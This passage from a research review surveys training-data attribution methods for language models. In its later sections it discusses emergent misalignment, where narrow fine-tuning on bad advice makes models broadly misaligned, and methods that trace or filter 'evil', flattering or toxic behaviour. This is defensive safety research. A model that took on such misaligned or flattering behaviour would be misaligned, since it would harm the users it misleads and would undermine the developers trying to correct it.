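A single score from the final checkpoint can't show when a passage mattered. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used Bayesian influence functions at successive checkpoints to see how influence changes. They expected sudden changes when a model moves from one way of handling its data to another. If a share $\pi$ of the sampled models are still in the old phase, the covariance between the losses on passages $i$ and $j$ gains an extra term,

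$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in passage $i$'s average loss between the two phases. If the move lowers both losses by 2, this term is 0.36 when a tenth of the models have moved and peaks at 1 when half have.

A training example's influence can also change sign during training. Lee and colleagues trained a tiny network to list the features of animals and plants. The "dog" example helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt its performance on "sparrow" later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining gave a similar pattern.

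The team measured the average influence between kinds of token in Pythia-14M, using 600 short sequences from the Pile. One kind was induction tokens, which complete a pair that appeared earlier in the passage, so a model can predict them by copying. Influence among these tokens began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed.

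Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how the model learned to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They used the same corpus but a different data order and different hardware, so their run was not a replay of the original.

They tested directly whether timing mattered, using an even smaller model with 3 million parameters. In separate runs with the same starting weights and data order, they gave induction tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps. When they did this very early, the model learned to copy later or not at all. Doing it after step 4,000 made the model learn sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000.

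This is good evidence that the same data can help at one point in training and hurt at another, at least in very small models. Methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which add up effects over training, could therefore give a total near zero both for a passage that never mattered and for one that helped early and hurt later. But the Pythia results concern broad classes of token, and the team did not try to trace an answer to particular documents.

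### Fine-tuning an open model is a different problem

Many of the results on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo in earlier sections come from fine-tuning, so they measure the effect of text the researchers added, not where the original model's knowledge came from.

Quirke and colleagues started with Deep Ignorance 7B, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text, then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent.

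Such a clear retraining result was possible because the fine-tuning run was short and entirely under their control.

Developers of open models could make outputs easier to trace to pretraining data by recording gradients during training. The dattri-LLM library already works with OLMo's training code, according to Liu and colleagues, though storing gradients for trillions of tokens would still be expensive.

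### OLMoTrace finds matching text, not causes

Ai2 offers a much faster way to search OLMo's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its full training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from mid-training and fine-tuning. On 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.5 seconds per response on a machine without a GPU.

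OLMoTrace is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Each comparison in a search halves the remaining range, so finding a phrase among trillions of positions takes only about 40 comparisons. From each position in the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data. It keeps the runs with the least common tokens, about 23 runs for a typical response, then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents with BM25.

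OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's weights to find matches, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the same response. Its developers warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the response, or even as evidence that it is true. They do suggest that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but Chang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the passages BM25 found had much less effect on the model than those TrackStar found.

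OLMoTrace is still useful for checking whether a phrase is original or where a claim might have come from. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to OLMo-2-32B's moral judgements in several languages. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning and about 1 percent in its decision. The decision may be much shorter than the reasoning, so we can't infer from these shares which part the model was more likely to copy.

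Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method, because each renamed variable broke the exact match.

### How much of pretraining the studies cover

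The studies differ enormously in how much text they examined:

| Study | Model | Text examined | Model weights used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | Command R, 7B and 35B | 2.5 billion tokens, sampled | one checkpoint per training stage |
| Chang and colleagues | Google model, 8B | 160 billion tokens, all of it | mainly the final checkpoint |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | up to 60,000 tokens, sampled | one checkpoint |
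| Lee and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 33,000 tokens, sampled | many checkpoints |
| Liu, Blanton and colleagues | OLMo-2-32B | 4.6 trillion tokens, all of it | none |

The only study in the table that estimated influence over a complete pretraining corpus used a model that Google trained for research. HCAI Lab's *Capabilibara* project has since applied TrackStar to a fully open model, OLMo3-7B.

No study in the table removed its highest-ranked documents from the pretraining corpus and then retrained a model with billions of parameters from scratch. One such run would take about as much computation as the original training. Sampling would also make the result hard to interpret. If a team scored only one document in a thousand and removed the best matches, hundreds of similar documents could remain among the unscored ones, and the model might hardly change.

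A fully open model allows a test that needs less compute, like the 100-step windows in *MathaMAGICal*. Researchers could replay a few hundred steps from a late checkpoint, with and without the top-ranked documents from those steps. This would measure the effect of real pretraining data in its original order, but only over the replayed steps.

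## Tests that filter the training data for known facts, grammar and unwanted behaviour

Removing the top-ranked documents from a large pretraining corpus and training again is too expensive for almost everyone, but many groups can do this test with a small model or a short fine-tuning run. Researchers have used two designs for the test.

In a known-property test, researchers pick a feature they can recognise in text, such as the word "himself", and delete every training sentence that contains it. They train a second model on the remaining data and confirm that it doesn't learn the matching behaviour. They then apply an attribution method to the model trained on all the data and check whether the method ranks the deleted sentences near the top.

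In a removal test, researchers remove the training examples that the attribution method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much the behaviour changes. They usually compare this change with the effect of removing the same number of random examples.

Both designs test the top of the ranking, unlike scores based on random subsets, but each can underrate a good ranking. A known-property test counts every sentence without the property as a mistake, even if the model learned from it. A removal test can underrate a ranking when the data are redundant. Suppose a model needs at least 50 supporting sentences to learn a fact, and the corpus has 80. Deleting 20 of them does not stop the model from learning the fact, even though all 20 were real sources, but deleting 40 does.

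A method can also pass either test and still not be worth using if a text search or an ordinary classifier would find the same data with far less computation.

### Grammar and facts in GPT-2-type models

The most careful known-property test comes from Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on everything and another without the sentences that showed the pattern. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair. These are the results for 5.6 billion tokens:

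| Pattern | Acceptable | Unacceptable | All data | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |

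Guessing would give 50 percent, so filtering removed the models' knowledge of three patterns but barely affected "there". The team suspects that its filter missed some sentences with "there". For the attribution test, it kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 69 pairs for "there" and 354 for reflexives.

The team scored a sample of 5 million training sentences with three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian. It ranked each training sentence $z$ by how much more it influenced the acceptable sentence $s^+$ than the unacceptable one $s^-$:

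$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

Since the two sentences are nearly identical, the subtraction should cancel out everything except the grammar. The table gives the precision in the top ten, meaning the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the filtered-out set:

| Pattern | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity | BM25 text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 86% | 78% | 77% | below K-FAC |
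| Negative polarity items | 51% | 45% | 35% | below K-FAC |
| Wh-islands | 50% | 15% | 37% | level with K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 30% | 20% | 12% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best of the three attribution methods on every pattern. On wh-islands, gradient similarity found more than twice as many of the right sentences as TrackStar, although Sindlinger and colleagues call gradient similarity consistently the weakest.

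The test's design almost guaranteed that BM25, a word search, would get a perfect score on reflexives. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves only the contribution of the two pronouns, and the team had used a list of such pronouns to filter the corpus. Still, an auditor looking for sentences with reflexive pronouns would have done far better with BM25 than with any of the three attribution methods.

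The filters were imperfect, which makes some of the scores hard to interpret. When the team checked 100 candidate sentences for wh-islands by hand, only 62 percent of the sentences the filter had flagged contained the pattern, and the filter had caught 62 percent of the sentences that contained it. If an attribution method found one of the missed sentences, the test counted that as an error.

A more serious concern is that the scores may not measure causes at all. For reflexives, precision was higher for models trained on less data. But the model trained on 68 million tokens got only 58 percent of the reflexive pairs right, and the version trained on filtered data got 62 percent. Filtering turned 276 pairs from right to wrong and 312 from wrong to right, which looks like chance. The high precision probably means that the method matched sentences with similar words, since the model had learned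 little about reflexives from any of them.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared precision on pairs that the full model had learned from the filtered-out data with precision on pairs it hadn't. Precision was nearly always higher on the learned pairs, as expected if attribution tracks learning, but the gap was rather small for reflexives and wh-islands.

### Facts are harder to isolate

The same team tested facts from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace. The team counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three of the fact's phrasings in the benchmark. They used only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 10 training sentences. This left 601 facts for the openly licensed corpus and 3,221 for a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

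For each fact that the full model knew, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both of the fact's entities. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was so common that deleting those sentences would remove a large part of the corpus.

Of the 113 facts that the model trained on the full openly licensed corpus answered correctly, the filtered model still got 61 right. It may have guessed them from information about similar entities or relied on sentences that the filter had missed. Excluding these facts left only 52 to test on this corpus and 261 on Wikipedia. On the openly licensed corpus, the filtered model also got 30 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model trained on text without the word "Warsaw" can't wrongly name it as the Czech capital. But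 the full and filtered models were also trained on their data in different orders, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

Precision in the top ten was at most 35 percent on the openly licensed corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than both, which seems to contradict Google's finding that BM25 is better at retrieving passages that state a fact.

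The subtraction explains the difference. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 with only the names of the two countries, so it ranks any sentence about France as highly as one about Paris. When the team ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. The original result is therefore weak evidence that attribution is better than text search at finding facts.

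In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may be real influences, since a model can often guess a capital from how frequently a city's name appears. Others look like side effects of the team dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. About 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

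How researchers run a method can matter as much as which method they choose. The Copenhagen group tried K-FAC and EK-FAC with compressed gradients and got almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. They then tried query batching, the 2023 Anthropic study's technique of compressing the queries instead of the training gradients. The resulting rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. On a small set of 16 pairs for each pattern, the precision of query batching was up to 6 percentage points below that of the best version and never above it.

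### Removing sentences that help indirectly

Many sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues had to count as errors were still relevant to the grammar. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "his" and "himself". Their test can't show whether it did, because they never removed those sentences.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues at Yale (2026) used a removal test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find out how models learn grammatical patterns from sentences that don't contain them. Earlier researchers had filtered out all the direct examples of various patterns and found that models often learned them anyway, so something else in the data had to be helping.

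The team trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, changing only the starting weights. It studied 15 patterns, again using pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Accuracy can't serve as a query because it jumps between right and wrong and has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a smooth loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)\bigr)$$

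Here $x^+$ is the acceptable sentence, $x^-$ is the unacceptable one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss gives more weight to pairs that are difficult for the model. A pair's gradient gets a weight of about 0.02 if the model scores the acceptable sentence higher by 4, and about 0.73 if it scores the unacceptable one higher by 1.

They then ranked every training sentence with EK-FAC, used hand-written rules to set aside direct examples of the pattern, and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They retrained with the same starting weights and data order and tested the model on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. In one comparison run, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies, and in another, they deleted the 60,000 sentences that BM25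 ranked closest to the vocabulary of the test pairs.

Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting the random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than deleting the sentences BM25 chose. Deleting the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3 points.

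This is the clearest case in which attribution found something that a word search did not. In general, the selected sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random ones did, but they met the structural conditions in the rules more often, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate for the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible. One exception was an influential sentence for a pattern involving reflexives, about television personalities who "portray themselves". It has the right kind of pronoun but not the relative clause that the rules required.

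That last figure suggests that a search for sentences meeting some but not all of the structural conditions would be a stronger baseline than BM25. Dai and colleagues didn't include such a search, which would need a grammatical parser but no gradients and might find many of the same sentences.

For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison favours the indirect evidence because the researchers selected it by influence but chose the direct examples at random, so the result doesn't show that direct examples matter less.

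The largest drops were mostly on patterns that the models had hardly learned. Accuracy on one type of question was only 31 percent, well below chance, before any data was removed. An exception is the pattern involving "only", where accuracy started at 82 percent and fell 42 points more than it did after random removal. The benchmark builds its pairs from templates with a limited vocabulary, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that deleting data may have changed the models' preferences among those templates rather than their grammatical ability.

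The Yale results suggest that a method can have low precision in a known-property test and still correctly identify what the model learned from. Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the Yale rankings, yet removing the rest of those sentences clearly hurt the models.

### Emergent misalignment and the choice of bad advice

Someone who wants to prevent an unwanted behaviour cares most about how the model behaves after it is retrained on the filtered data. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning on bad data, is a good case to study because the fine-tuning needs so little computation that it can be repeated many times.

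Jaburi and colleagues reported the first removal test on this problem in a 2025 paper, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, which *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as a withdrawn conference submission. They compared filtering by attribution with filtering by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. According to Quirke and colleagues, attribution reduced misalignment as much as WildGuard did, and in some cases more.

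Much of the same EleutherAI group later published a more detailed study, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and ran separate experiments with advice about cars and education. Every example was bad, so they asked whether some did more harm than others.

Misalignment has no single correct text to compute a loss on. The team therefore sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions and had another language model score how well aligned each answer was. The query gradient for a question $x$ weights each answer $y_i$ by how far its score $r_i$ is from the average for that question:

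$$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

If the average score is 5, an answer with a score of 9 gets a weight of 4 and an answer with a score of 1 gets −4. Anything the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

The team removed a fifth of the career advice in several ways and trained 12 models for each, varying the initial adapter weights and the data order:

| Advice removed | Share of misaligned answers |
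|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about the same |
| Most influential fifth (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth (WildGuard) | about 47% |

Attribution clearly beat the classifier here, and it also produced larger differences on the other two datasets. When the team split the data into tenths by influence and trained on each tenth alone, the rate of misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range. It was 20 percentage points below random selection for the least influential tenth and 20 points above it for the most influential. Ranking by WildGuard's scores produced a similar but mostly shallower slope.

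The setup put WildGuard at a disadvantage, though. It correctly labelled all the advice as unsafe, so the team had to rank examples by its confidence, which its developers hadn't designed it for. Paulo and colleagues think a better measure of harmfulness might do better.

They also tried a more ordinary dataset, half good advice and half bad. Filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate as much as filtering with EK-FAC. WildGuard also gave a random piece of bad advice a higher harm score than a random piece of good advice 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for EK-FAC. The paper still describes EK-FAC as the better filter here, which seems to contradict its statement that the two had equal effects. On this dataset, attribution at best matched WildGuard, a classifier that takes one pass over the data and doesn't require training the misaligned model first.

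A developer who found this dataset would want to delete all the bad advice, so ranking it by influence wouldn't help much. Removing the most influential fifth still left 40 percent of answers misaligned, and even the least influential examples produced a misaligned model when the team trained on them alone. The ranking is more useful for research into why some bad advice generalises. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice slightly under 80 percent of the time, instead of about 95 percent, so the difference may be partly that those examples were less effective at teaching the bad advice itself.

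EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity, which is much faster. The team used the faster method on ten other Qwen and Llama models, and for most of them it again separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones better than WildGuard did.

Absolute misalignment rates from this kind of study may not be comparable across papers. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially shift the misalignment measured by the standard benchmark. Comparisons within one study are safer because every model answers the same questions.

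### Concept Influence: tracing a trait instead of an answer

A model's answer contains much more than the trait an auditor cares about. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice but also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

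Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or flattery. If $a(x)$ is the activation for a test input $x$ at a chosen layer, the score of a training example $z$ is, up to its sign,

$$\nabla_\theta\bigl(v^\top a(x)\bigr)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

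This is the usual influence formula with a different query. It takes just as long to compute, but the team also derived two shortcuts. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The second also drops the matrices that relate activations to parameters, which removes the test input from the formula, so the score depends only on how the training example lines up with $v$.

The first shortcut, Projection Difference, compares the activation for the training response with the activation for the response the model would have given anyway. Chen and colleagues had already proposed it in their work on persona vectors. Vector Filter is simpler still and uses only the activation for the training response:

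$$v^\top\bigl(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top a(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a training prompt, $y$ is the response in the dataset and $y'$ is the model's own response. These are the times to score 1,000 examples, leaving out the time needed to fit the Hessian:

| Method | Time | Speed relative to Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 s | 20 times |
| Projection Difference | 142 s | 8 times |
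| Influence functions | 1,161 s | about the same |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 1 |

The 20-fold speedup therefore applies to Vector Filter, not Concept Influence. Vector Filter also needs no gradients and works on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer could screen a dataset before training on it. In practice, it is a classifier that needs little compute and takes a model's activations as input instead of the text.

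The team tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets that were half normal and half harmful: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the model again, and used another model to rate how "evil" or flattering the retrained model's answers were.

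On Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results for the "evil" trait on all four datasets. The shortcuts also beat influence functions when the training data resembled the trait, as with medical advice and opinions, but were much less reliable when it didn't. A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse elsewhere. On the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This weakness matters because auditors most need help finding unexpected causes.

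The pattern varied across models and datasets. Projection Difference reduced flattery in Qwen the most on the opinions and medical data, and all the concept-based methods beat influence functions on Llama.

Vector Filter, the simplest method, worked best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. The difference in "evil" scores is small in absolute terms, but this experiment showed no advantage from using gradients, which takes 20 times as long.

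None of these experiments seems to have included an ordinary text classifier like WildGuard. The datasets were half normal and half harmful, the same split on which WildGuard did so well for Paulo and colleagues. WildGuard would probably have detected the bad medical advice easily but might well have missed the wrong sums. Paulo and Jaburi worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent evidence.

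### Suppressing single tokens

IF-Guide, the 2025 method for making models less toxic, scores individual tokens, since a harmful document may contain only a few harmful words. Coalson and colleagues adapted influence functions in this way after finding that the standard version was poor at identifying toxic training text. They also added a penalty during training that discourages the model from producing the worst-scoring tokens, and reported up to ten times less toxicity than in a model trained normally.

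IF-Guide penalises tokens instead of deleting them, so its results depend on the penalty as well as the ranking. The fairest test of the influence scores would apply the same penalty to an equal number of tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier.

The Bergson team's biosecurity experiment is closer to a plain removal test. Removing the tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the test loss about 21 times as much as removing random tokens did.

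Random removal is a weak baseline. Separating the specialised text from the general text wouldn't have helped much, since 85 percent of the fine-tuning dataset was already specialised. But a classifier that scores individual tokens, or even a list of technical terms, could have done much better than random removal, and Quirke and colleagues report no comparison with either. They also appear to have measured the loss on the same questions they used for the query. The result is good evidence that MAGIC can find the tokens that help with a particular test, but weaker evidence that removing those tokens would reduce a model's knowledge of the subject more generally.

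### Using attribution in an audit

The comparisons with simpler methods suggest that an auditor who can describe the suspicious text in a training set should start with a word search or a classifier. Both are quick, neither needs the model's gradients, and their mistakes are easy to inspect. Attribution is then worth the extra computation on the text that remains. Dai and colleagues followed this order when they used rules to set aside direct examples and then used influence scores to find what else was helping the model.

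Even then, an audit is harder than most of these experiments because an auditor often has only the model's output, while Sindlinger and colleagues usually had a matching wrong sentence to subtract. When the team ranked sentences using only the acceptable version, precision changed little for "there", wh-islands and facts but fell sharply for reflexives and negative polarity items.

The auditor may also lack access to the model and have to compute scores on a similar one. Paulo and colleagues tried this across three model families. Scores from one model helped somewhat to filter another model's data, but they worked best for the model that produced them. Scores from different models broadly matched on which examples were harmful but differed on which mattered most.

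A plausible list of sources does not establish a cause either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced features linked to misalignment back to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written style therefore seems to matter as well as the subject, and deleting every story about a villain might remove a lot of harmless fiction for little benefit. The documents could still have had an effect during pretraining, however, because fine-tuning does not reproduce pretraining. The researchers had also searched a stand-in for the real pretraining corpus.

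Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes have consequences for people when audits are used to decide who gets paid or blamed. If authors were paid according to the rankings for facts, the writer of "Buenos Aires, October 23." could earn more than someone who explained the fact in a full sentence. Before acting on a ranking, an auditor could remove the flagged data and an equally large set chosen by a classifier, then retrain with several seeds. Such retraining is feasible for fine-tuning data. Validating the rankings for the Yale group's small models took 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.
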